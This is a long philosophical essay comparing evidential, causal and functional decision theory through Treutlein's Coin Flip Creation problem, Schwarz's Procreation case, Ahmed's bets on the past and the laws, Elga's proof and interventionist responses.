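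A variation with two worlds clarifies what the evidential reasoner gains. Suppose that Omega uses a quantum coin and each result occurs in half of all worlds. One version of the agent then gets $1 million and the other gets $1,000. If she cares only about herself, EDT still recommends taking one box, because that would reveal that she is the version who gets $1 million. If she cares equally about both, Treutlein says, she should be indifferent. The two always act in opposite ways, so they get $1,001,000 between them whatever she does.

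### Adding a simulation

In Treutlein's second version, Omega tosses the coin and builds the agent as before, but then simulates her decision and puts the $1 million in the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Treutlein expects that updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT, would now recommend one-boxing. FDT would too, because the simulation runs her decision procedure.

Treutlein finds it odd that the best choice should change when the correlations between the agent's choice and her payoff have not changed. Heads still goes with one-boxing and a full box, and tails with two-boxing and an empty one.

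A follower of FDT will answer that correlation was never what mattered, but this only repeats the theory. A better answer is that the two versions have different outcomes if Omega ever makes a mistake. Suppose it builds 1,000 agents, 500 after heads and 500 after tails, and gets 1% of each group wrong. Five agents whose coin landed heads take both boxes, and five whose coin landed tails take one. Those last five find nothing in the opaque box in the first version, but they find $1 million in the second, as long as the simulation is accurate. So the agent's choice makes a difference to what the opaque box contains only in the second version.

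If Omega never makes mistakes, no such agents exist, and Treutlein could ask why a real agent should care what would have happened to them. Causal theorists and followers of FDT would both reply that comparing options always means imagining an act one might not perform. Like critics of CDT's treatment of exact copies, Treutlein objects that this kind of comparison includes results the story rules out, whereas an agent using EDT compares only histories that could have happened.

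### Whether she has a choice

Many people object that the agent has no choice, because Omega has already made it for her. Treutlein answers that everyone is in this position if physics determines what people do, and that choices in the ordinary Newcomb's problem are just as fixed. Even an agent who knew her whole program would have to treat her decision as uncertain while making it, or she couldn't compare her options.

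A choice can be fixed and still respond to reasons. A chess program always plays the same move in a given position, but it would play a different one if the position called for it. If Omega put a fixed instruction in an agent's brain to take one box (or both), she will follow it even if she hears a conclusive argument against it, so there is no point in advising her. If Omega gave her a decision rule instead, she acts on her own reasoning, much like someone whose upbringing taught her to think in a certain way.

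Neal reports that Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered it "idle" to ask what an agent should do in such situations if her earlier character determines her choice. Mackie softened this for cases where character doesn't rigidly determine the choice, so the predictor can be wrong. Treutlein can use this exception. If Omega succeeds only 60% of the time, four in ten agents act against their design, and it is hard to maintain that none of them has a choice. EDT still recommends taking one box and CDT taking both. The objection therefore applies to a flawless maker but doesn't settle the dispute between the theories.

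Neal requires less freedom than Mackie does. In his version of Newcomb's problem, participants must be able to reconsider and possibly change their conclusion, but their choices need not be undetermined. He rejects the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's view that deliberation merely reveals an opinion the participant already had before the prediction, because people sometimes change their minds completely. The paper *Newcomb's problem*, which uses diagrams like Mackie's, treats a choice as free if it is open to the player's rational deliberation. By this definition, an agent is free if she acts on a decision rule she got from Omega, but not if she acts on a fixed instruction.

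Philosophers of religion similarly dispute whether people can act freely if God knows what they will do. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, cites Don Locke, who thought that an infallible predictor gives the chooser every reason to think she has no choice, and Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, who concluded that the choice would be an illusion but that the chooser would have to behave as if it were real. Craig disagrees with all three. If God knows that someone will take one box, it follows that she *won't* take both, but not that she *can't*. If she were going to take both, God would have believed that instead.

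Craig's defence works by making God's belief depend on the agent's choice. It doesn't help the agent in the Coin Flip Creation problem, because the coin landed first and Omega built her to choose according to how it landed, rather than foreseeing her choice and arranging the coin to fit. Even in the second version, where the contents of the box depend on what the simulation chooses, that choice depends on the coin.

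The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey came to doubt that even ordinary Newcomb problems are real decisions. He thought people who know so much about how their acts correlate with the state of the world can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. So by making up her mind, she can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlations.

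Suppose a fairly reliable witness has told Omega's agent that the coin landed heads, so she is 90% sure she will take one box. If she decides to take both, she becomes nearly certain that she will, and would have to conclude that the witness was wrong. But if she had seen the coin land heads and was sure that Omega never fails, she couldn't coherently consider taking both boxes an option. Joyce's reply therefore works only if she has some doubt about the coin or Omega. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that EDT gets them wrong.

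### Three teachers and their orphans

Another objection accepts that the agent chooses but denies that EDT deserves credit for the million. A commenter imagines three teachers who raise orphans. One teaches CDT, one EDT, and one the family of theories that includes FDT. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and gives each teacher one child from each group.

When the children meet the boxes, the first teacher's two pupils each conclude that they should take both boxes. The one whose coin landed tails does so. The other finds, to her surprise, that she has taken only one box, and she gets $1 million. The EDT teacher's two pupils each mean to take one box, but the one whose coin landed tails somehow takes both. One of the third teacher's pupils also ends up with $1 million and the other with $1,000, so the teaching made no difference to the children's earnings.

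Treutlein replies that Omega wouldn't have to work this way. If the teachers could change how the children decide, the link between the coin and the children's choices would disappear. To guarantee the link, Omega could have made each child so that the wrong teacher wouldn't persuade her. The children would then do what they wanted, and none would be surprised by her own actions. Treutlein jokes that if the commenter isn't convinced by EDT, that may be a sign that the commenter's own coin landed tails.

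The reply succeeds against the detail about children who act against their intentions, but the objection doesn't depend on that detail. Suppose Omega makes the children selectively persuadable, so that three come to believe in EDT and get $1 million each, while three become two-boxers and get $1,000 each. Every follower of EDT is now rich, but if the EDT teacher had been twice as eloquent, there would still have been only three full boxes, because the coin landed heads only three times. This is a clear case of what Wells calls better opportunities. A follower of EDT can accept this. She will say that she wants to find out that she had the better opportunity, and that she can do so by taking one box.

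Treutlein also tries to extend the example to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made its prediction ten years ago, and the agent has since studied with one of the teachers. She will feel as free as she would if the prediction were ten minutes old, and a good predictor will have taken her lessons into account.

The commenter answers that her choice should depend on what the predictor was predicting. If it predicted what she would do today, lessons included, the prediction still depends on her reasoning today, and she should take one box. If it predicted only what her younger self would have done in a standard Newcomb's problem ten years ago, the prediction doesn't depend on how she reasons after the lessons, and she should take both. Treutlein largely agrees, and doesn't think this contradicts his main points. The distinction does show why his coin differs from a predictor,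 though, because the coin didn't depend on the agent's reasoning at any age.

### Which world she lives in

One commenter was wary of the problem because some agents can't be in it. If Bob always takes one box, Omega can't put him in a world where the coin landed tails without changing him. The defender of FDT similarly called the agent's decision "completely redundant", since the coin has settled what she does in either case. Treutlein concedes that to an outsider the setup looks less like a decision problem than like Omega forcing someone to pick a box.

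Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, thought the same fact was a reason to take one box. He asked the agent to identify with the algorithm doing the reasoning rather than with a particular body running it. Omega never lets an algorithm that takes one box reach the boxes in a tails world, and puts a different agent there instead. The algorithm's choice therefore determines which of the two worlds it lives in. The heads world is a bit better, because the agent in the tails world has a different decision theory and might use the money poorly. If the algorithm cares about both worlds and expects its counterpart to spend the money equally well, the choice doesn't matter.

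Nesov also concludes that if Omega tells the agent, before she chooses, how it built her, she should choose as she was built to, whether that means taking one box or both. An algorithm that always does what Omega tells it to expect can exist in both worlds.

Another commenter reached the same recommendation using a form of updateless decision theory in which an agent looks for proofs about what would follow from each act. She can prove from the description of the problem that if she takes one box, she will find $1 million, so a selfish agent takes one box. She doesn't need to prove that the coin landed heads.

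Treutlein welcomes both arguments but asks why they shouldn't also apply to the smoking lesion. An algorithm that refrains from smoking might make it more likely that it runs only in people without the lesion. If the theory's defenders accept this, he suspects that the theory is just an updateless version of EDT, and he thinks EDT would be easier to state precisely. Otherwise, they need to explain how the coin differs from the lesion.

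Omega's method could distinguish this case from one in which a gene or lesion causes smoking. Suppose Omega has a stock of decision procedures and installs one that takes a single box if the coin lands heads, or one that takes both if it lands tails. To choose, Omega has to model what each procedure would do. If the agent's procedure had a different output, Omega would have installed it only after the other result of the toss. The agent therefore has functional decision theory's usual reason for taking one box, even in the first version. Whether someone has the gene or lesion doesn't depend on a model of their reasoning, so a smoker has no such reason to give up smoking.

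If Omega instead adds a fixed instruction to whatever brain is available, it doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as Treutlein supposed, but this method also leaves the agent with the least choice. His case therefore seems to count against FDT only where there is most reason to doubt that it is a decision problem.

He could avoid both difficulties with a less capable maker. The maker might know from records that children with a certain temperament usually grow up to take one box, and give the agent that temperament if the coin lands heads. The agent would then reason for herself, and nobody would have modelled her reasoning. But this is very close to Neal's case of a lesion that affects the decision rule, except that a maker replaces the lesion, and it doesn't change the position of either causal or evidential theorists. One commenter makes a similar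 complaint about Treutlein's method, which starts with the verdict that one should take one box from Omega and ends by defending EDT's advice in medical cases. Someone else could start with the usual medical verdict and reject EDT by an argument of the same form.

### A father who faced the same choice

Unlike Omega's coin, some of the causes that produce people can reason. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called *Procreation*, in which a person wonders whether to have a child. He is sure it would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if he is miserable.

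Under FDT, he compares what would happen under each recommendation FDT could make. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have taken the advice, and he himself would probably not exist. If FDT recommended having children, he would probably exist and be miserable. He prefers the second outcome, so FDT recommends that he have a child.

Heighn, in *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, puts figures on this. Let a life without children be worth $1,000,000, a miserable life with children $100,000, and not existing nothing. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the father did what FDT recommends. Then FDT values the two options as follows:

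Having a child: 0.99 × 100,000 = $99,000

Not having a child: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

With these values, having a child is the better choice if the probability that the father did what FDT recommends is above 10/11, or about 91%. Below that, FDT recommends remaining childless.

CDT treats the son's existence as settled, so he doesn't have a child, because not having one is worth $1,000,000 and having one is worth only $100,000. EDT gives the same advice, because he already knows that he exists and neither choice can be evidence that he doesn't. Here FDT takes account of the agent's origin and EDT doesn't, whereas in the Coin Flip Creation problem EDT took account of it and FDT (at least on Treutlein's account) disregarded it. EDT considers an origin when the agent doesn't know it and could learn about it from her act, while FDT considers one that contains her own decision procedure, even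 if she already knows how things turned out.

Schwarz thinks the result is even stranger than FDT's advice about blackmail. A disposition to refuse blackmailers can benefit the person who has it, because people who know about it may leave him alone. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count such effects. But the son's disposition never affected his father. Under FDT, he supposes that the theory itself gives different advice, in which case his father would have chosen differently too. Schwarz wonders why the son shouldn't suppose only that he is the kind of person who remains childless. His father's choice would then stay the same, and the son could be happy.

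A defender of FDT might reply that the son should consider what would happen if his own procedure had a different output, not if FDT made a different recommendation. His father's choice would then vary with his own only if the two men ran the same procedure. If Kollin is right that real agents use different shortcuts, a father and son who both try to follow FDT may run different procedures, and then FDT would recommend remaining childless. This would answer *Procreation*, but the same reasoning stops FDT from recommending cooperation between two people like Alice and Sue.

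### Whether the case is unfair

Heighn accepts that FDT recommends a miserable life here but attributes this to how the problem is set up. The father follows FDT, so the son's existence depends on his own choice if he follows FDT, but not if he follows CDT. In Heighn's view, the two sons therefore face different problems. If the father had followed CDT instead, a son who followed FDT could remain childless and be happy. Heighn proposes a revised case, *Procreation\**, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the son.

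Suppose there are 1,000 families of each kind and the fathers are 99% reliable. If everyone follows FDT, 990 sons exist, and these sons have children and are miserable. If everyone follows CDT, only 10 sons exist, and they are happy. Heighn concludes that FDT does better in the revised case.

In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid denies that the original case was unfair, arguing that a son who follows FDT could have done better by not having a child, as CDT recommends. Heighn had answered that the son could choose only whether to have a child, not whether to follow CDT.

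Omnizoid seems to be right on this point. Suppose two sons both had fathers who followed FDT. Both sons already exist and have the same two options with the same results, and the one who follows CDT ends up happier. Their problems differ only in that the other son uses the same decision procedure as his father. FDT's critics dispute whether that difference should affect his choice, so it can't be used to show that the comparison is unfair.

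The revised case raises a more basic question, which a reader put to Heighn: why should the son worry about whether he exists when he already does? Omnizoid develops the objection with a case in which a predictor creates only people who he predicts will cut off their own legs. Life with legs is better than life without them, which is better than no life at all. Heighn thinks that a person in this position should cut off her legs, because her decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head before she exists. Omnizoid replies that by the time she can decide anything, she is certain to exist, so losing her legs gains her nothing. Being the kind of person who would do it may be beneficial, but that doesn't make doing it rational.

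Heighn concedes part of this in replying to the reader. The question "Should I procreate?" is misleading, because the person asking might not exist. If we assume that he exists and decides exactly as his father did, he will have a child, and Heighn grants that little is left to decide. Critics made the same objection to the Coin Flip Creation problem. It applies only if father and son are certain to choose alike, so the son still has a choice to make if they are 99% likely to do so.

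Other defenders argue that the case is impossible. A commenter on Schwarz's essay argues that the father had a child only because his own father had also followed FDT, and that the same is true of the grandfather. The chain has to start with someone who had no such reason to have a child. Under FDT he would have remained childless, so none of his descendants would exist.

Schwarz answers that he meant all his cases to allow for error, so nothing in them is impossible. The regress does show that his story needs a mistake somewhere. The first follower of FDT in the family either failed to do what the theory recommended or wrongly believed that his own father had followed it. But people are often wrong about how their parents made decisions, and one such mistake is enough to get the family started.

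The commenter also argues that if the father was only likely to choose as the son does, FDT still does better because it makes the son likelier to exist. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in *Procreation*. He would judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, however those problems came about, because he thinks the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right. He admits he can't prove this to someone who prefers a different test.

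A defender of FDT quoted in the same discussion rejects this test, arguing that someone facing a blackmailer can't assume he is real. He may be a hypothetical version of himself whose response determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The same objection applies to Nesov's view of the coin. An algorithm may determine which worlds contain it, but the woman in front of the boxes is already in one of those worlds.

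## Bets on the past that determined the choice

A lesion, a school or a gene only partly determines an act. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any past moment, together with those laws, fully determines it. Ahmed uses this idea in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, in a case called Betting on the Past. An agent who is certain of determinism has to take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is true if and only if an earlier state of the world caused her to take the second bet.

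| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the first bet | +$10 | −$1 |
| She takes the second bet | +$1 | −$10 |

The first bet leaves her $9 better off than the second whether P is true or false, and she can't change the past. Under CDT, if p is her probability that P is true, the first bet is worth 11p − 1 and the second 11p − 10, so she should take the first. But if she takes it, the past didn't cause her to take the second, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, P is true and she gains $1. The $10 win and the $10 loss never occur. Under EDT, the second bet is worth $1 and the first −$1, so she should take the second.

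A follower of CDT can foresee this. As she becomes sure that she will take the first bet, p falls to zero, so the first bet is worth −$1 and the second −$10. She therefore accepts a certain loss of $1 to avoid a loss of $10 that nobody could suffer. She never wavers as Mary did over shooting Alfred, because the first bet looks $9 better whatever she expects to do.

Followers of EDT can point out that they always do better here. Weatherson (2024) thinks, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, that such comparisons prove little, because for almost any two theories there is a case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse, as it does in Wells's problem with the light. Causal theorists can also say that people who take the second bet had the better opportunity, since P was true for them. But they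 then have to say that each of these people passed up $10 that no one could have collected without a different past or different laws.

### Entailment instead of correlation

The tickle defence doesn't work here. In the gum case, an agent who noticed her craving could be 95% sure she had the gene, and she would stay 95% sure whether she chewed or not. Suppose the agent in Ahmed's case notices a strong leaning towards the second bet and becomes 95% sure that P is true. If she takes the first bet anyway, P is certainly false.

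The same is true of anything else she might learn, as long as it leaves both bets open. To screen off her act from P, a fact would have to settle whether P is true, which would also settle which bet she takes. A carrier who has seen her genetic test can still either smoke or abstain, but an agent who knows that P is true and is certain of determinism can't coherently regard the first bet as an option. The link between her act and P holds because the past and the laws entail her act. It doesn't come from a survey, so she can't dismiss it by saying that she is unlike the people surveyed, and only doubt about determinism could weaken it.

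With Ahmed's payoffs, the two theories disagree only if the link is almost this strong. If an ordinary predictor replaced the past and was right with probability R, the second bet would be worth 11R − 10 under EDT and the first 10 − 11R. EDT would recommend the second bet only if R was above 10/11, or about 91%. With a predictor like Neal's, which is right 70% of the time, the first bet would be worth $2.30 and the second −$2.30, so both theories would recommend the first. In Newcomb's problem, they disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

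### What the bet is about

CDT's recommendation depends on how P is worded. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz points out that if the past caused the agent to take the second bet, then she takes it. On this reading, she can make P false by taking the first bet, so P is within her control and CDT also recommends the second bet. CDT gives the same recommendation if the bookmaker decides whether to pay by watching which bet she takes, because the money then depends on her act rather than the distant past.

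For P to be outside her control, it must be a claim about how things were arranged long ago, say 10,000 years ago, that entails her act only when combined with a particular theory of the laws. She must also care about that arrangement for its own sake, so that nobody has to settle a bet. Ahmed gives more careful versions, and Schwarz thinks that CDT might well recommend the act corresponding to the first bet in a version like this. He is weakly inclined to agree with that advice. The ancient state amounts to a prediction of what she will do, and she has no more control over it than over the contents of Newcomb's box.

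In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara defends CDT but finds it absurd to choose the bet that is sure to lose. So even people who take both of Newcomb's boxes have different intuitions about this case.

The wording of P seems to matter to FDT as well. If P is about what the ancient state leads her procedure to do, then whether P is true depends on the procedure's output, and she should take the second bet. If P only lists where the particles were, it contains no model of her reasoning, and it is unclear whether she should imagine the list changing with her output.

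### A bet on the laws of nature

Schwarz thinks Ahmed's companion case is the real challenge to CDT. An agent has strong evidence for L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and wants only to tell the truth. Raising her hand affirms L and keeping it down denies L, so it seems obvious that she should raise it.

McNamara explains how CDT can go wrong here. Many causal theorists compare acts by asking what would happen if the agent did each of them, and they answer using David Lewis's account. On that account, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have occurred. Suppose that L is true and she raises her hand to affirm it. If she had kept her hand down to deny L, the past would have been the same, so L would have been false and her denial true. So whenever she would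 tell the truth by affirming L, she would also tell the truth by denying it. And if L is false whatever she does, only the denial is true.

Suppose she is 99% sure of L and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down. By this reasoning, affirming L has a 49.5% chance of being truthful and denying it has a 50.5% chance. Both figures would change if she had a different expectation about her own act, but denial would still be ahead by one percentage point, the probability she gives to L being false.

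In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how someone who denied L might defend herself to a colleague. She says that she believes L, but that because she denied it, L would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she could not have told the truth. Schwarz traces the problem to a fact about logic. The distant past and the laws are outside her control, but together they entail her act, which she does control. She can't hold both fixed while she imagines acting differently.

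He adds a case that is awkward for EDT too. Suppose she has strong independent evidence for L and for a claim about the past. Together, the two entail that she will accept their conjunction, which she must now accept or reject. She is very probably right if she accepts it, but certainly right if she rejects it, because she could reject it only if it was false. EDT therefore recommends rejecting something that all her evidence supports. Defenders of EDT can answer that nobody who rejects the conjunction is ever wrong, but Schwarz thinks she should accept it.

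### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no method of imagining alternative acts gives the answers causal theorists want in both the bet on the laws and a problem he calls Newcomb on the past. In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, given L, entails that the agent raises her hand. She would greatly like H to be true, but slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and keeping her hand down corresponds to the extra thousand. By the usual argument for two-boxing, she should keep her hand down, whereas in the bet on the laws she should raise it.

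Elga's proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it. EDT and most versions of CDT are theories of this kind, and they differ only in how they carry out the supposition. The proof comes down to this:

1. In Newcomb on the past, keeping her hand down has to be better however small her preference for doing so. Supposing that she keeps it down must therefore leave H at least as probable as supposing that she raises it. Call the probability of H if she raises her hand h.
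2. If she raises her hand, L can be true only if H is true. Affirming L is therefore truthful with a probability of at most h.
3. If she keeps her hand down, L is false wherever H is true. Denying L is therefore truthful with a probability of at least h.
4. So affirming L is never better than denying it.

If h is 50%, for instance, affirming has at most a 50% chance of being truthful and denying has at least a 50% chance, even if she started out 99% sure of L. The same steps show why she can't hold both the past and the laws fixed. If she did, the probability of L would have to be at most h and the probability that L is false at least h, which is impossible if she thinks L is more likely than not.

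EDT avoids the proof's conclusion by giving up two-boxing. Elga, a causal theorist, lists several other responses but does not choose one. Someone could claim that people do influence the laws, or give up two-boxing only in strange cases like this. Wedgwood's theory gives both verdicts because it doesn't evaluate acts by supposing they are performed, but it has other problems.

Elga also notes that the agent has the same probabilities in both cases but wants different things. The agent must therefore be ignorant of her own values or mistaken about them in at least one case, rather like Demski's robots.

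### Probabilities that change with the prizes

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that an agent who follows causal decision theory would not keep the same probabilities in both cases. When she learns what the prizes are, she changes her mind about what she will do, and so about what the laws predicted. Fusco illustrates this with an example involving predictors in New Jersey.

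An agent in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go. The agent starts out 75% sure that she will stay, so she is 75% sure that the money is in Hoboken. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, this difference makes her more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look better still, until she is certain that she will stay.

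In the second problem, a richer predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the agent would stay. The agent can get another $5 only by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, so under CDT the agent should go. She begins with the same 75% in both problems but ends certain of staying in one and certain of going in the other. Fusco concludes that Elga has shown only that no single set of *final* probabilities could yield both verdicts.

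If the agent faces both predictors at once, adding their prizes together creates a new problem in which neither act dominates. Staying is then better only if she thinks she is less than 20% likely to go. Two-boxers have no settled view about that problem.

Unlike Skyrms, Fusco lets the agent choose any act that will look best once she is nearly certain of doing it. The agent may therefore also take the bus for the $15, even though going looks worse at first.

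This answers the argument that, given Elga's proof, CDT must fail in one of the two cases, but it is less clear that it rescues the bet on the laws. Suppose the agent has almost decided to affirm L and is therefore almost sure of H. If H remains as probable as before when she imagines her hand down, L must be false in the imagined case, so denying L again looks at least as good. The second and third steps of the proof apply to any single set of probabilities, including the final one.

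The New Jersey predictor might have been wrong, so the agent can imagine arriving in Secaucus while the money is in Hoboken, but she can't imagine acting against both H and L. Fusco leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that an agent in New Jersey doesn't need to know. That is plausible when the prizes are in Hoboken and Secaucus, but in the other bet the prize depends on whether L is true.

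### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Another approach is to ignore outcomes that can't happen. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe Simone, who is sure that determinism is true. Someone offers her a bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she will refuse the bet. The bet is worth about $9,900 under ordinary CDT, using her initial probabilities. Yet if she takes the bet, she can only lose. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet in the hope of an outcome that would break the laws.

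Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent evaluates each act by first excluding the states in which she knows that the laws rule the act out. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one, and calculates the act's expected value as CDT does. For Simone, accepting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. In Ahmed's case, the first bet is worth −$1 and the second is worth $1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor could be wrong, so the agent excludes no states and takes both boxes.

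The method also covers cases in which a state rules out only one of several acts. Suppose there are three possible pasts, each of which rules out a different one of three acts. The first act would pay 100, but only in the past that rules it out. Each of the others pays 10 in both of the pasts that allow it. An agent who was confident enough of the first past would choose the first act under ordinary CDT. Under the selective theory that act is worth nothing and the other two are worth 10 each. Sandgren and Williamson use this case against causal theorists who reply that an agent with a determined choice has no decision to make. (Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, had similarly argued that the value of one of her options is undefined.)

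Sandgren and Williamson deny that crossing out outcomes is EDT under another name, since the agent crosses out an outcome because the laws forbid it, not because her act would be evidence against it. But it is unclear how certain she must be that the laws forbid it. Suppose she is only 99% certain that winning $10 would break the laws. If she needs complete certainty, she crosses nothing out and takes the first bet, so a 1% doubt reverses the advice. They also consider requiring a high probability, or requiring knowledge, but do not choose among the three standards.

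Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that causal decision theory handles Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. One apparent exception is a problem in which the predictor worked out the agent's choice from the ancient past and the laws of nature. An agent who was certain that the predictor had made no mistake would rule out the case in which she takes both boxes and finds the million. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

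Sandgren and Williamson leave the bet on the laws for later work. Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* offers a related rule for getting both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases right. The agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect. In the bet on the laws, assuming that denying L is compatible with those facts gives her no reason to doubt L, so denying it would probably be untruthful.

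### Counterfactuals without miracles

The bet on the laws caused trouble because Lewis's account lets the laws vary with the act. Cian Dorr objects to this account in a 2016 paper that McNamara discusses. He imagines Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. Dorr proposes instead that the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed in microscopic detail all the way back.

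If CDT uses Dorr's account, it recommends affirming L. It also recommends the second bet, because P would have been true if the agent had taken it. Ahmed objects that a theory relying on this non-causal dependence of the past on the present no longer deserves to be called causal.

Schwarz prefers Dorr's version to EDT but has a similar worry. Taking the second bet wouldn't bring about the welcome state of the ancient world, so he doesn't see why taking it is a good thing to do. He also describes a mirror image of the bet on the laws, in which God has told the agent about the ancient state and she is asked to affirm or deny that it obtained. Suppose the state and the laws entail that she affirms it. On an account like Dorr's, if she had denied it, the state would have been different and her denial would have been true. She is again under pressure to deny something she has excellent reason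 to believe.

McNamara therefore lets the context determine what the agent holds fixed. In the bet on the laws, the question at issue is whether L is true, so she holds the answer fixed and affirms L. In Newcomb's problem, she holds fixed what is in the box and takes both boxes. In Betting on the Past, two questions are at issue, one about the ancient state and one about the laws, and she can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara has her hold neither fixed and average over all the ways things might have been different. His version of CDT then gives each bet the same value as EDT does, and she takes the one that gains her $1.

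This gives McNamara all the verdicts he wants. Elga had suggested that such an approach was worth exploring, but warned that it is hard to specify in general what an agent should hold fixed, especially in choices that combine the two kinds of bet. Schwarz's conjunction of L and a past state is such a choice. If the agent holds neither part fixed, McNamara's theory will presumably agree with EDT that she should reject the conjunction.

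Schwarz once considered a theory that could avoid this. The agent would treat the conjunction as a state in which rejecting it is untruthful, even though she can't reject it in any possible world where it is true. The theory would then have to assign values to contradictory outcomes, and he didn't see how it could. He has since become tempted to say there is no fact about what she should do in either the bet on the past or the bet on the laws. In the bet on the laws, that would mean giving up a verdict he finds obvious.

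## Where the chain of causes is cut

Neal's lesion and Omega's coin fit the same causal diagram. An earlier factor, G, influences which decision rule an agent has, and the rule produces her act. G also determines something else she cares about. (If G works through a desire, as in Fred's case, the desire takes the place of the rule.)

Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 have G. Of these, 90% have a rule that leads them to act (for example, to smoke), compared with 10% of the other 500. Acting is worth $1,000. Everyone without G, and no one else, also gets $1 million.

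| | Act | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Have G (no million) | 450 | 50 |
| Lack G (get $1 million) | 50 | 450 |

A follower of EDT conditions on her act. Of the 500 people who refrain, 450 get the million, so refraining is worth $900,000 on average. Only 50 of the 500 who act get it, so acting is worth $100,000 plus the extra $1,000, or $101,000.

A follower of CDT cuts the link between her rule and her act by treating the act as if someone had set it from outside, so that it gives her no information about her rule or about G. She then has a 50% chance of getting the million whether she acts or refrains, so refraining is worth $500,000 and acting is worth $501,000.

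An agent could also cut the chain one step earlier, between G and her rule. Setting her rule from outside would determine her act but leave G unchanged, so the figures would again be $500,000 and $501,000.

In a variant of this case, the million depends on the agent's rule and not directly on G. A predictor examines each person's rule and pays $1 million to 90% of those whose rule leads them to refrain and to 10% of those whose rule leads them to act. Conditioning on the act and cutting at the act each give the same figures as before. But setting the rule now changes the chance of getting the million, so an agent who cuts the chain at the rule should refrain.

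| | Million depends on G | Million depends on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | Refrain $900,000, act $101,000 | Refrain $900,000, act $101,000 |
| Cut at the act | Refrain $500,000, act $501,000 | Refrain $500,000, act $501,000 |
| Cut at the rule | Refrain $500,000, act $501,000 | Refrain $900,000, act $101,000 |

A survey of people's acts and payments would give the same results in both versions. Only someone who cuts the chain of causes at the rule has to know which version she is in.

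### The choice as an intervention

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between causal and evidential theorists is misplaced. Both sides can maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities, but evidential theorists condition on the act, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. In a passage quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek say the two sides disagree about "the causal processes at work" when someone decides, not about any principle of rational choice.

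In the diagram, this is a second cause of the act, I, which has no causes of its own and can set the act whatever the rule is. Researchers who use such diagrams usually assume the *causal Markov condition*, which implies that two things are correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or we already have information about something they both affect. None of these holds for I and G, so the chance of the million given an intervention to refrain is still 50%, and the evidential formula gives the causal answer.

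Hagmayer and Sloman found that people tend to think of their choices as interventions. This is harder in Newcomb's problem. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent who sees herself as intervening has to suppose that the predictor can't foresee what she will do, although she knows its record is good. An interventionist can reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but should choose for the unlikely case in which she is.

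In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz makes three objections to the proposal. The first is that there may be nothing that can serve as I. Earlier causes could fully determine the agent's choice, and the predictor could still make mistakes because its evidence about those causes is poor. Most people think robots are in this position, and robots still have decisions to make. The second is that some things that could serve as I are irrelevant to the agent's decision. Random electrical fluctuations in her muscles would count as interventions if they sometimes moved her hand, but she doesn't control them.

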